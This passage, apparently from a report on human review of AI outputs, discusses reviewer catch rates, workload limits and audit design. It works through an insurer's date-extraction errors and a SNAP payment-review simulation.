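Epping and colleagues tested a related method on a platform where 290 people labelled blood cells. People got feedback on a third of the images, which had known answers. In the other images, 20% of the cells were cancerous. When the images with feedback also had 20% cancerous cells, individuals giving yes-or-no answers missed roughly 35% to 40% of the cancerous cells. Raising that share to 50% reduced misses but caused more false alarms.

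Less evidence supports workload limits, because none of these experiments varied the length of the queue. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that a reviewer clearing several hundred items a day lacks the practical means to reject them. At 300 items in eight hours, each would get 1.6 minutes. Clinicians in simulations took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note, according to *For the record*. An organisation could find its own limit by planting errors on busy and quiet days and comparing the catch rates.

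### A catch rate of 50% compared with 80%

The insurer's model got 100 of 1,000 dates wrong. The cutoff let 21 of these through and sent the other 79 to handlers, in a queue of 300. The table shows what happens at different catch rates if the handlers never change a correct date.

| Catch rate | Errors corrected | Errors missed in the queue | Errors left in all 1,000 dates | Review success rate |
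|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39%, as in the programming experiment | 31 | 48 | 69 | 84% |
| 50% | 40 | 39 | 60 | 87% |
| 80% | 63 | 16 | 37 | 95% |
| 90% | 71 | 8 | 29 | 97% |

When the catch rate falls from 80% to 50%, 23 more errors remain. Overall accuracy drops from 96.3% to 94%, below the insurer's 95% target, while the review success rate is still 87%.

Sending more dates to review would not make up for this. If the handlers caught only half the errors, 50 would remain even if they checked all 1,000 dates. If they caught 80%, checking 300 dates would leave 37 errors.

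When a reviewer misses an error, the review can also prevent its later correction. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates AI checks on US food-assistance payments, followed by ordinary review of the cases that the AI didn't flag. Flagged cases get no second review, so any error the first reviewer misses remains uncorrected. The same would happen at the insurer if it audited only the dates that skipped review. Also auditing some of the handlers' finished cases could find those errors.
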